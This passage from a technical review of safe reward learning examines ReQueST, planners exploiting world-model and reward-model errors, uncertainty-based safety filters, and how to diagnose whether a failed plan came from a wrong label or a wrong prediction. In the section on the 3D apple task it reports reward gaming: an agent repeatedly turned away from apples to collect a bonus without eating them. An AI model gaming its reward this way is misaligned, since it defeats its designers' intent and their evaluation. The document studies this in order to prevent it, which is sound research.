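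The navigation task produced the strongest safety result. In the test, the point started in the upper right corner, near the trap, instead of the lower left. The ReQueST classifiers marked every unsafe state in the evaluation data as unsafe, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. The baseline classifiers recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal.

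Several conditions made this result easier to get. The researchers wrote the world model by hand as a formula that adds the velocity and some random noise to the current position to get the next one, so the loop was not tested against a learned model's prediction errors. Each one-step query could jump straight into the trap. The labelling program looked up whether a position lay inside the goal or the trap, so every answer was correct. The results come from three random seeds.

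The starting corner also ensured that the baselines would miss the trap. At the top speed of 0.01 per step, a random walk ends about 0.32 (0.01 × √1000) from its start after a full 1,000-step episode, but the upper right quarter of the square begins 0.71 away.

Reddy and colleagues chose this mismatch to test whether the learned rewards would carry over to new starting states. When they evaluated the digit and navigation models without it, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse, because labels on real trajectories were more useful when the agent would act in the same environment. The 75% figure therefore measures what can happen when an agent starts near a hazard that its training data never covered. It doesn't show that imagined queries are better in general.

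In *Car Racing*, however, ReQueST beat both baselines even though the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. The world model was learned from random driving, and each query was a 50-step clip that began from a real frame. The baseline agents rarely left the road and produced similar clips, so their classifiers were poor at distinguishing good, neutral and unsafe transitions. The labelling program was less reliable than in navigation. According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, it was a reward model trained on many expert and random drives.

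### Which queries made the difference?

Reddy and colleagues tested whether ReQueST had beaten the baselines only because its queries could include states that no agent had visited. They added a baseline that used the same generative model but drew its queries at random, which in navigation meant points spread evenly over the map. ReQueST still learned faster than this baseline on the digits and in navigation, and it produced a significantly better agent in *Car Racing*.

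Random queries are reasonable on a small map. If a trap covers 3% of the square, the chance that 100 random points all miss it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A 50-step drive is harder to sample well, because random steering covers only a small part of what a car can do.

The researchers then removed the query rules one at a time:

| | Digits | Navigation | *Car Racing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Image generator only | Formula written by hand | Learned from random driving |
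| Length of a query | One image | One step | 50 steps |
| Change between training and test | Different digits | Opposite starting corner | None |
| What the comparison measured | Probability given to the correct digit | Accuracy at points spread evenly over the map | Reward collected by the agent |
| Removal that hurt | Disagreement, and novelty while labels were few | Disagreement | Minimum reward most of all |

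Removing only the maximum-reward rule, which imitates a planner, did no harm in navigation. This may not count against using the planner as an adversary that looks for places where the safety label is wrong, because the navigation score was average accuracy over the map. A small false-safe patch barely changes that average, even if every plan goes through it.

Other rules may also have made up for the missing queries. The first maximum-reward queries exposed an error in the upper right corner, but novelty queries also went to the corners. One-step queries leave out the route, so the navigation task never tested the loop against complete plans.

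*Car Racing* was a better test because the score was the reward the agent collected, and because the query search resembled the deployed planner, with both using gradients to adjust 50 steps of driving. In the example clips that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues put online, the maximum-reward query shows the car driving down the road and taking a turn, which a labeller would find little to correct in. The minimum-reward query shows the car leaving the road as quickly as possible.

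Searching for high predicted reward helps only if some of the states it finds are mislabelled. In *Car Racing*, the bigger problem seems to have been a shortage of labelled examples of grass, which the minimum-reward queries supplied. The result might have been different in a game with a less obvious hazard, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test one.

### Human labellers in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether ReQueST would work with imperfect human data and more complex images. Their agent saw a simulated arena in first person and had 900 steps, about 15 seconds, to eat three apples. Two lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

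In one version the arena had no walls, and the episode ended if the agent fell off the edge. In the other, the environment used the distance between two red blocks to communicate the reward, so an agent that pushed the right block could corrupt its own reward for the rest of the episode. Each version came in three sizes, and the hazards were closer to the apples in the smaller arenas.

Most of the human work went into the world model. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each (160 in total) exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe, and recorded about 15,000 trajectories. Drawing the reward curves took another ten hours, with eight spent on 500 clips made from random actions and two on 200 clips that the search had optimised for high or low predicted reward. The loop thus ran for two rounds, and only the second used queries aimed at the reward model's mistakes.

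For comparison, the researchers trained R2D2, a conventional reinforcement learning agent that learns by trial and error, on the environment's own rewards. At the cliff edge, R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes.

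Rahtz and colleagues report that ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20. All of ReQueST's unsafe events were mistakes contractors made while exploring, because the agent did not act in the real environment until it was deployed. The reduction would therefore have been the same if the researchers had skipped the second round. It came from having people explore instead of an untrained agent, and it could probably have been larger, because the researchers made little effort to prevent the contractors' mistakes.

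The deployed agent's behaviour is more informative about the reward model. The agent made very few errors at the cliff edge. It touched the blocks more often than it fell off, mainly because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

R2D2 barely managed the block task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the episode ended and outweighed the reward for apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, partly because a learned model computed its rewards from the image, so moving the blocks couldn't change the reward in the same way.

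### Learning about a cliff without a fall

Because of the contractors' mistakes, the world model's training data included some falls and collisions. To test whether these were necessary, Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, then trained a new world model, generated new clips, collected new reward curves and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before.

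This worked because the labels covered the area around each hazard. Contractors had instructions to give the lowest possible score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge or to a block. The world model only had to predict the approach to a hazard, which the safe trajectories contained, and the planner could steer the agent away before it reached states that were missing from the model's training data.

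Some safe states become unsafe almost instantly, with no visible approach to the hazard. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot opening its grippers while holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises. A robot might also rarely need a warning about dropping the cup if it stays close to behaviour that people scored well, such as carrying the cup with its grippers closed. Staying close to such behaviour would not have been enough in the block arenas, where the hazard lay on the way to the apples.

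When the team replaced reward curves with the three class labels from the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple per episode. The agent ate an apple in only about 10 of the 500 random clips, so the classifier had very few examples of the "good" class. A reward curve gives some information even when the agent never reaches an apple.

### What did the second round add?

Rahtz and colleagues don't report how the agent behaved between the two rounds or how many false-safe states the 200 optimised clips contained. The study therefore can't show whether the search for mistakes made the agent safer.

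The researchers trained reward models on different fractions of the full set of reward curves, which mixed random and optimised clips. Performance stopped improving at roughly 250 curves. But they measured performance in apples eaten, so the plateau doesn't show that 250 curves are enough for safety. A smaller set can easily omit a rare hazard. If 5 of the 700 clips revealed a particular mistake, a random selection of 250 would miss all five about 11% of the time, and the number of apples eaten might not change.

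The reward model's error on held-out clips also did not predict the agent's behaviour well. According to Rahtz and colleagues, one reason was that the clips came from random or optimised actions, so they did not necessarily cover the states the deployed agent would visit. Another was that the hand-written bonus for eating an apple made the agent sensitive to small differences in predicted reward, and people struggled to judge distances consistently enough to get those values right.

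The researchers started building a better test set by walking up to apples inside the world model and scoring the results themselves, but gave up because doing this for six environments took too long. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the environment itself. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world application, where a trial run could cause the accident that the method is supposed to prevent. The reported count of unsafe events during training includes only the contractors' mistakes, so it leaves out any falls during these trial runs.

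### The agent exploited the bonus

The researchers added the bonus because the reward curves alone would have taught the agent to walk up to an apple and stay there. The bonus was 100 points, given when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. That pattern was supposed to mean that the agent had approached an apple and eaten it.

The agent found another way to produce the same pattern. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left the picture, then turned back and did it again. Each turn could earn another 100 points without the agent eating anything.

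More labels would not have solved this problem. The instructions told contractors to score a picture with no visible apple as zero, so the reward model correctly predicted a low reward when the agent turned away. The mistake was in the bonus formula, which counted the apple as eaten when the agent lost sight of it. The query search also could not target this behaviour, because it left out the bonus.

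Rahtz and colleagues concluded that the reward model needed some memory of earlier frames. A single frame without an apple can't show whether the agent ate the apple or looked away.

### A weak planner at deployment

The deployed planner compared 128 action sequences at a time. In each, the agent would turn left or right for a random number of steps and then walk forward for the rest of the 100-step plan. The agent carried out the first 50 steps of the best sequence and then planned again. If every turning step is equally sharp, only 201 different plans are possible, one with no turn and 100 in each direction.

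The search that made the queries was much less restricted. It could adjust both forward movement and turning at every step, for a total of 100 values in a 50-step clip. Rahtz and colleagues couldn't use the same gradient search at deployment because the bonus jumps from 0 to 100 and has no useful gradient.

A planner this limited can exploit only some of the errors in a reward model. Its plans never include a step backwards or a second turn, so it can't plan a route to a false-safe state that takes more complicated movements to reach. The agent's good record at the cliff edge may be partly due to its simple plans. The cross-entropy planner described in the first section compares 9,000 sequences and keeps refining the best ones, so it might have found errors that this planner missed with its 128 simple sequences.

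It is still better to use the stronger search for the queries than for deployment, because the labeller then sees behaviour that the deployed planner might not find. But the experiment can't show that the reward model would remain safe if someone later replaced the planner with a better one. Even the simple version took about 15 minutes on 50 machines to run a 15-second episode, so a much larger search would have taken a lot of computation.

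### Later comparisons

ReQueST has since served as a baseline for newer methods. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) studied how an agent can learn a person's preferred arrangement of objects from a single demonstration. If someone places a triangle between a circle and a square, its position relative to both might matter, or it might only need to be close to one of them.

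Netanyahu and colleagues' method proposes a change to its current explanation, then generates an arrangement that would score differently under the old and new explanations. The person's answer helps decide between them. They report that this took fewer queries than the baselines and generalised better to new environments. The tasks were about goals, not hazards, so the comparison doesn't show which method would find more unsafe states marked as safe. It does suggest that testing a specific explanation can reduce the number of labels a loop needs, at least when the possible explanations have a known structure.

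Kazantzidis and colleagues reran ReQueST in *Car Racing* with a real person as the labeller. Each 50-step query took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate. Their best ReQueST model needed 75 queries with 49 labels each, or 3,675 labels. The person spent about 102 minutes labelling and another 242 minutes waiting for the computer.

The researchers compared this with a version in which the person drove around inside the world model for five minutes and then labelled clips from the recording. Both versions used the same kind of labels and classifier. The best model trained on the recorded clips needed 2,205 labels, which took about an hour. Its agent also collected more reward over ten test drives, although the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.0605). They found no difference in how much time the two agents spent on the grass.

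In this game, hours of searching for informative queries brought no measurable safety benefit over five minutes of free driving. But time on the grass is an imprecise measure of labelling errors, because the *Car Racing* rewards can make a short cut across the grass worthwhile even if the classifier labels the grass correctly. An agent that Kazantzidis and colleagues trained on the true rewards also drove on the grass.

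Changing the form of the feedback had a clearer effect. The agent trained with DROPJ, which uses safety-weighted preferences, spent significantly less time on the grass than the agent trained on class labels from the same kind of recording (p = 0.0149). The DROPJ agent drove more slowly through turns and stayed on the road. The improvement came from using preferences instead of labels and from the weight given to safety, without any search for the reward model's mistakes.

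Kazantzidis and colleagues also measured the diversity of the clips, and the human driver's scored 25.64, compared with 14.38 for ReQueST's. A few kinds of state appeared only in the ReQueST clips, and the researchers thought these were probably rare situations that the agent didn't need to prioritise. Rare situations could be the most interesting ones for someone looking for false-safe states, since a person driving for five minutes may never think to try them. The researchers suggest training first on the human driver's clips, then running one or a few rounds of optimised queries to cover what the driver missed, but they did not report testing the combination.

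## Is the label wrong, or the world model's prediction?

When a plan looks safe and the agent still ends up in a hazard, the fault may lie in the safety label or in the world model, and the agent's behaviour alone doesn't show which. Suppose a robot has to turn on a narrow ledge. The world model predicts that it will stop 7 cm from the edge, and the safety label marks that state as safe, but the robot slides further and falls. The label was correct, because a robot that stopped 7 cm from the edge would be safe, but the world model's prediction of where the robot would stop was wrong.

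As with the slip on the grid, a labeller who inspects the imagined state will only confirm its label. Marking that state as unsafe because the robot fell would be worse. The classifier would learn to flag a harmless position as unsafe, and the world model would still underestimate how far the robot slides.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the error in a learned reward in the same way:

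```
error in predicted reward  ≤  L × distance(predicted state, true state)  +  ε
```

Here L is the fastest rate at which the reward model's output can change as the latent state changes, and ε is the reward model's error when it gets the correct state. If L is 2, the distance is 0.3 and ε is 0.05, the error can reach 0.65, and perfect labels would remove only 0.05 of that. The distance tends to grow over a long imagined trajectory, so a reward model that is accurate on each individual state can still score a long plan incorrectly. The bound applies to smooth scores, such as a classifier's probability. The safe-or-unsafe label changes abruptly at a threshold, so a tiny prediction error near the threshold can flip it.

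### How a longer search can make a plan worse

Tian and colleagues measured model exploitation, a planner's gain from prediction errors, by executing the planner's current plan after every iteration of its search. Their clearest case was Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The world model was DINO-WM, a released model that predicts the future in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder. The planner was the cross-entropy search described in the first section. It minimised the predicted cost, which was the distance in that feature space between the predicted final state and the goal image. The true cost was the same distance, measured from the frame the simulator actually reached.

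Over 148 problems, the plan's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost began to rise after iteration 11. At iteration 30, the plan failed on 64 (52%) of the 122 problems it had solved at some iteration. In all 61 problems that allowed a comparison between a failing plan and an earlier successful one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

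They also executed 50 candidates from a single iteration to compare their predicted costs with their true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. At iteration 20 only 44% was, so by then the planner was choosing between candidates mostly on model error.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect in a simple case. If the prediction errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the candidates are in reality about equally good, the best-looking of N candidates looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N). That is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. A cross-entropy planner draws each batch near the previous winners, so the formula is only a guide to its behaviour.

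Gradient planners have the same problem, which matters for ReQueST because its query search follows gradients. *CriticJEPA* (2026) writes the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism. A step that lowers the predicted cost can therefore improve the plan, increase the optimism, or do both. In 720 planning situations, the predicted error kept dropping over 90 steps of a gradient planner while the optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

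Only some combinations of model and planner behave this way. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Those seven included three world models and two planners, the cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the candidates and gives more weight to those that score better. In the other six combinations, the final plan failed on at most 8% of such problems. DINO-WM had no such failures on two other tasks, so a result on one task is weak evidence about another.

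These figures are for a single search whose plan the agent carries out in full. Replanning hides much of the damage. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and with a second plan the agent reached the goal in 88% of problems.

The tasks also measure only whether the agent reached its goal. They contain no hazards or safety labels, so the 52% is not a rate of unsafe plans. A model that wrongly predicts that an agent has passed a wall could also wrongly predict that it has stopped short of a cliff, but the study doesn't show how often a planner would exploit such an error.

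### Why the model's own scores don't reveal the failure

One possible defence is to reject plans that the world model scores as suspicious. Tian and colleagues took problems that the planner had solved at some point and tested whether each of several scores could separate later plans that failed from those that still worked. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

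| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In the Cube task, a robot arm moves a cube. The first three scores use only the predicted states, which the planner has already optimised to look like success. On Wall, the predicted final state of all but one of the failing plans was as close to the training data as a real frame. A labeller who looked only at that state would see an ordinary picture of an agent at its goal.

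Limiting the actions to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube the share stayed at 16%, because the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

### The planner had found an error in the training data

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to DINO-WM's training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions that accompanied them. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal. As a result, it underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

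The researchers then fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator. Success after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. When they read the corrected positions from the images instead, success reached 0.85. Extra training didn't explain the gain, since on a separate set of 50 problems, success was 0.42 after the same fine-tuning on the original positions and 0.84 after fine-tuning on the corrected ones.

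These stored positions, which the paper calls labels, record where the agent was rather than whether it was safe. Someone could have relabelled imagined states for months without correcting the error, because nobody had checked whether the positions matched the images. Comparing the planner's results with the simulator exposed a fault in the data that ordinary validation had missed.

The study also offers a repair that needs no corrected data. A small network, called an inverse-dynamics model, looks at two consecutive latent states and estimates the action that led from one to the other. The researchers trained it on real frames and applied it to the predicted states of each candidate plan. If the planned actions and the actions read back from the prediction disagree, the plan gets a penalty. They call this the round-trip check:

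```
r(plan)     = average over steps of  ‖ action read back − action planned ‖²
new cost    = predicted cost + weight × r(plan)
```

Suppose a plan calls for a movement of 12 units, but the change between the two predicted states looks like the result of a 5-unit movement. The penalty for that step, before weighting, is (12 − 5)² = 49. If the predicted states implied a movement of 11.5 units, the penalty would be 0.25.

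Each predicted step in these models covers five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same next state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. On a similar two-room task, its estimates explained 96% of the variation in the sum, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than predicting their average.

With the check, success on Wall after 30 iterations rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and the share of lost problems fell to 10%. Success on Cube rose from 0.64 to 0.79. For MPPI with a third world model, JEPA-WM, success on Wall rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Stopping the search at its best iteration gave a success rate of only 0.56 on Wall, and penalising disagreement among five predictors gave 0.61.

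The six combinations that had lost few problems did not improve significantly with the check, and success fell in several of them, from 0.67 to 0.52 in one. It makes sense to measure exploitation first and add the check only where the planner needs it. The check also can't correct a safety label, because it tests only whether the predicted movement fits the planned actions.

### When only the scoring is wrong

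Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied the opposite case. Their planner searched the true simulator, so its predictions were exact and any exploitation had to come from the learned reward. That reward was a network trained to score behaviour from comparisons that people or programs had made between pairs of recorded clips. The planner was MPPI, started from a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. Bakshi and Bose varied how strongly it favoured the highest-scoring candidates, and they call the search harder when it favours them more strongly.

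Harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward model agreed with 75% to 97% of the comparisons held out from training. The most extreme case was a robot arm opening a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of this task without knowing which clip was better, and 97.6% of the answers, excluding ties, matched the true ranking. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search and in none of the 20 with hard search. The imitating policy alone had opened it every time.

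So even with exact predictions and accurate labels, the reward model made mistakes on the plans that the search proposed, and its accuracy on held-out clips didn't reveal them. More labels solved the problem on one task but not on another. With 2,000 comparisons made by a program, harder search raised the score on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but on a task where the arm slides a plate, it cut the score from 977 to 319.

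Planning with the true reward served as a control. On the drawer task, it beat the imitating policy by 1,090 to 898, so search was useful there when the scoring was right. In a task with a hopping robot, harder search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the planner planned only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls. Relabelling would not have removed the part of that loss caused by the short horizon.

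This study also measured reward rather than safety. It is useful here because its set-up uses exact predictions, so only the scoring can be wrong.

### Imagined escapes from danger

World models can also predict a recovery that would not happen. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around two forbidden regions. The training data contained no drives into one of them. When the world model predicted such a drive, the car entered the region, and the next predicted image showed it in a safe place outside.

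A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it with a safer one if it could lead to an unavoidable failure. The filters in this study learn which actions are dangerous from imagined trajectories. If those trajectories contain escapes that are impossible in reality, the filter learns that a dangerous action leads somewhere safe, even if the label on the final imagined state is correct.

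Their method, UNISafe, treats a transition as a failure when the world model is too uncertain about it. It trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state from the same data, ten for the car and five for the robot tasks. This is disagreement among predictors, unlike the disagreement among reward classifiers in ReQueST. Each network also predicts how noisy the next state will be. UNISafe computes

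```
u = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions
```

If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, u is close to zero, and the event may be random. If each network predicts a different, narrow range of outcomes, u is large, which suggests that the data didn't cover the situation.

The researchers set the threshold for u using recorded trajectories held out from training, 500 of them for the car. For each trajectory, they took the value of u that 95% of its transitions stayed below. They used the 476th smallest of these 500 values as the threshold, so about 95% of ordinary trajectories have a value under it. This procedure, a form of conformal prediction, limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that any particular share of unfamiliar hazards will exceed the threshold.

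A state counts as a failure if the classifier marks it as unsafe or if u is above the threshold. The filter then learns to avoid both kinds of failure, along with states that make them unavoidable. An imagined escape no longer helps because the filter treats the uncertain jump as a failure.

In the car task, Seo and colleagues trained both filters on 1,000 safe drives and 50 random ones. Adding the uncertainty rule reduced the share of unsafe states the filter accepted as safe from 30% to 5%. On 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing towards the hazard, the share of safe drives rose from 63% to 82%. Over all possible starts, the two filters were about equal, at 98% without the rule and 97% with it, because most starts weren't dangerous.

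They also ran two robot-arm tasks. In simulation, the arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

On a real robot arm playing *Jenga*, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The failure rate was 82% with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe.

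Another experiment with the car helps separate the two kinds of error, because it shows that a filter can be much less accurate than the failure classifier it is built on. With 100 random drives in the training data, the classifier was 89% accurate, but the ordinary filter scored 75%, averaged over safe and unsafe states. UNISafe scored 92% with the same data. With 500 random drives, both filters reached 97%. The better coverage improved both the world model and the classifier, so the whole gain can't be attributed to either one.

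The uncertainty u helps only when the predictors disagree. *When World Models Lie* tested UNISafe on a car that entered a slippery zone and went 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors had all learned the normal speed, so they agreed on the wrong position, and u stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. But the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera image rose sharply as soon as the car reached the zone. The paper uses that distance to adjust the filter while the robot is running (covered in a later section). In a more complex robot-arm task, UNISafe instead repeatedly flagged the situation as unfamiliar, and the robot stalled.

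A world model may also predict one possible outcome when another occurs. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement might serve the egg or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot can't see. A filter that considers only the usual prediction can miss the bad outcome. The paper's filter instead searches for the worst transition that is plausible given the data. In tests on a real robot arm, failures fell from 44% to 13%.

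### Finding the cause of a failed plan

If a trusted simulator is available, engineers can find out which component failed by replaying the plan:

1. Check the record. The safety label must have marked every predicted state as safe, or this isn't a case of a plan that looked safe.
2. Replay the same actions in the simulator from the same starting state, and find the first state that is unsafe in truth.
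3. Compare the predicted states with the true states up to that point.
4. Run the safety label on the true states.

If the agent replanned along the way, the replay should use the actions it took, and each prediction should come from the plan in effect at the time.

Return to the robot on the ledge, and suppose that the ground crumbles within 5 cm of the edge, so any distance below 5 cm is unsafe. The robot starts 12 cm away and makes two moves. All three plans in the table looked safe and ended in a fall:

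| | Predicted distance (cm) | True distance (cm) | Label says unsafe below | Label on the true final state | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12, 8, 4 | 12, 8, 4 | 2 cm | Safe | Label |
| Plan B | 12, 9, 7 | 12, 7, 3 | 5 cm | Unsafe | Prediction |
| Plan C | 12, 9, 7 | 12, 7, 3 | 2 cm | Safe | Both |

For plan A, the prediction was exact, but the classifier marked an unsafe position 4 cm from the edge as safe. This is a false-safe state, which relabelling can correct.

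For plan B, the label correctly marked the predicted final position, 7 cm, as safe and the true one, 3 cm, as unsafe. The error was in the world model's prediction. Restarting the model from each true state shows how far off it was on each move. From 7 cm, it predicts that the second move will end at 5 cm, but the move actually ends at 3 cm. The model was off by 2 cm on each move, so its final prediction was off by 4 cm. It needs training on the two real transitions, from 12 to 7 cm and from 7 to 3 cm, along with the actions that caused them.

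Plan C needs both repairs. If engineers correct only the label, the world model still predicts a stop at 7 cm, which the corrected label marks as safe, so the planner can choose the same plan again. If they correct only the world model, it predicts a stop at 3 cm, but the old label still marks that as safe. Either repair alone would look as if it had failed. To correct the label, the labeller has to see the true state at 3 cm, because the imagined state at 7 cm is safe.

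Distances between latent states have no physical units, so engineers need a baseline to judge them. They can encode the simulator's images, measure how far the results lie from the predicted latent states, and compare that distance with the usual error on held-out recordings. Seo and Bajcsy warn that nearby latent states can still represent physically impossible outcomes, so it is safer to compare positions, speeds and contacts as well where the simulator provides them. If the encoder leaves the hazard out of the latent state, the encoded and predicted states may match even though the prediction has missed the hazard. The next section covers this problem.

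When outcomes are partly random, one replay isn't enough. If the egg flips in three replays out of ten and the world model predicted a clean slide, the model predicted a possible outcome but missed the flip. If the simulator never reproduces a failure that happened on the real robot, the simulator or the recorded starting state may be wrong, so the replays can't reliably show whether the label is correct.

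A failure can also come from the planner's search. In step 1, the record may show that the system predicted trouble and acted anyway because the planner found nothing better. Jia and colleagues test for this by scoring a plan that is known to work. On PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, DINO-WM rated the known solution, which the planner had never tried, above all the recorded candidates in 17 of 20 failures.

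Replacing the world model with the true dynamics and checking whether the failures disappear can mislead. *IMWM* (2026) made that replacement with the same search budget, and the planner barely improved and did worse on one task. The cause was the planner's failure to find good plans, but an engineer might have blamed the scoring.

With enough replays, the same comparison can show whether a whole system's errors come mostly from the label or from the world model. Jia and colleagues applied one cost to both the predicted and the true outcomes of plans on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on true outcomes but only 0.54, close to chance, on predicted ones, so the main fault was in the predictions. If a safety label produced those two numbers, the next batch of data should come from the robot's movements, since new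 labels on imagined states would leave most of the problem unsolved.

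## Can an imagined state be labelled correctly, and by whom?

The loop needs a labeller who can tell whether an imagined state is unsafe. An imagined state exists only as a latent vector, so the labeller judges a picture that a decoder makes from it. If the picture is unreadable or leaves out the hazard, the labeller has to guess, and the guess goes into the training data as if it were a correct label.

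### Queries that people can't read

Baum and Lang ran into this problem in 1992. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten characters and had the computer compose the images for people to label. Many were hybrids with no recognisable character, so people couldn't classify them. An image on the border between two classes can be very useful to label, but it may look like neither class.

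ReQueST's disagreement rule also looks for borderline cases. Reddy and colleagues reduced the problem by searching the latent space of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels. The disagreement queries were ambiguous but still looked like digits, while the novelty queries looked grainy.

Searching the latent space produced incomprehensible clips in *Car Racing*, even when λ, the weight on plausibility, was high. The researchers therefore fixed the first frame of each clip to a real one and restricted how the search could change the later frames. For each action, the world model predicts a mixture of five possible outcomes and gives each a weight. The search could change the actions and these weights, but not the states directly, so every new state was a blend of outcomes that the model had proposed. The researchers also added a penalty for moving the weights far from the model's own.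 In their main experiments, they set λ to ∞, so the search could change only the actions.

The best value of λ depended on the task. An intermediate value worked best for the digits, and ∞ worked best in *Car Racing*. In navigation, the researchers compared only 0 and ∞, and 0 was essential for learning the task. They suggest favouring realism when the agent will meet the same kinds of state as in training and strange queries are hard to label. They suggest giving up some realism for more informative queries when the agent will start somewhere very different.

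Programs supplied all the labels, so these results don't show which queries people can interpret. The digit program was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with labelled examples and returns the digit that fits best, even if a person would reject the image as meaningless. The navigation program only had to look up a position. *Car Racing* was the only task in which the labeller had to judge a moving scene, and the most realistic setting performed best there.

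Most of the *Car Racing* clips made with λ = 0 showed the same behaviour as the realistic clips, but in a more extreme and less believable form. The exception was the novelty query, where the car stayed still in the realistic clip but headed for the white void beyond the edge of the map with λ = 0. A person could reasonably call the void unsafe because it isn't road, or refuse to label it because no car could get there.

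### When an unreadable picture counts as safe

The human labellers in the 3D apple task worked with small, imperfect pictures. Rahtz and colleagues found that apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and that long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks weren't visible in the first frame, the world model could generate some in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent where it was more likely to see the blocks.

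Contractors scored each frame either −10, for coming too close to a hazard, or from 0 to 10. They gave a 0 to frames with no visible apple and to frames too blurred to show what was happening.

This rule is reasonable for apples, because an agent that misses a blurred apple loses only a little reward. When the labeller can't tell whether a state is hazardous, though, the same rule labels it safe.

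Suppose 100 imagined frames show the agent at the cliff edge, but 60 are too blurred to read. The contractor gives −10 to the 40 clear frames and 0 to the rest. If the reward model learns to tell the two groups apart, it predicts 0 for the blurred frames, so a plan whose frames at the edge are blurred avoids the penalty. If it can't tell them apart, it predicts the average, −4, which a nearby apple worth 7.5 could outweigh. With a yes-or-no safety label, 0 would count as safe, so following the instructions would make the blurred frames false-safe.

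The next search may then return more blurred clips, since blur now avoids the penalty. The contractor will score them 0 again, which matches the model's prediction, so the loop finds no counterexample.

It would be safer to let labellers answer "can't tell" and to leave those frames out of the training data. The classifier would still be unreliable on such frames, but it wouldn't learn wrong labels for them. Labelling every unreadable frame as unsafe is more cautious, but it causes false alarms wherever the world model renders the scene poorly. Engineers can also generate a shorter clip that starts from a real frame close to the suspected hazard, or replay the actions in a simulator.

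Rahtz and colleagues don't report how many frames contractors scored 0 because of blur, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their agent rarely fell off the cliff, which suggests enough frames near the edge were clear.

They also looked for bad labels by training a small reward model on the curves, listing the curves it fitted worst and correcting the mistakes, and they repeated this until they found no more. The curves at the top of the list tended to have significant problems. This method finds careless mistakes, but it can miss an error that everyone makes in the same way, because the model learns to reproduce it. The method can also flag correct labels. A label that exposes a false-safe state contradicts the current model, so it may appear near the top of the list, and a hurried reviewer could replace it with a wrong one.

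### Hazards that the camera doesn't show

Even a perfectly sharp image can fail to show a hazard. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax was unsafe above 72°C. A colour camera could show some of the wax melting but not its temperature, which an infrared camera could measure.

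The researchers trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images. They labelled the frames automatically from the infrared readings. They then trained a safety filter in each world model to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter that used both colour and infrared images did so in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of its trials.

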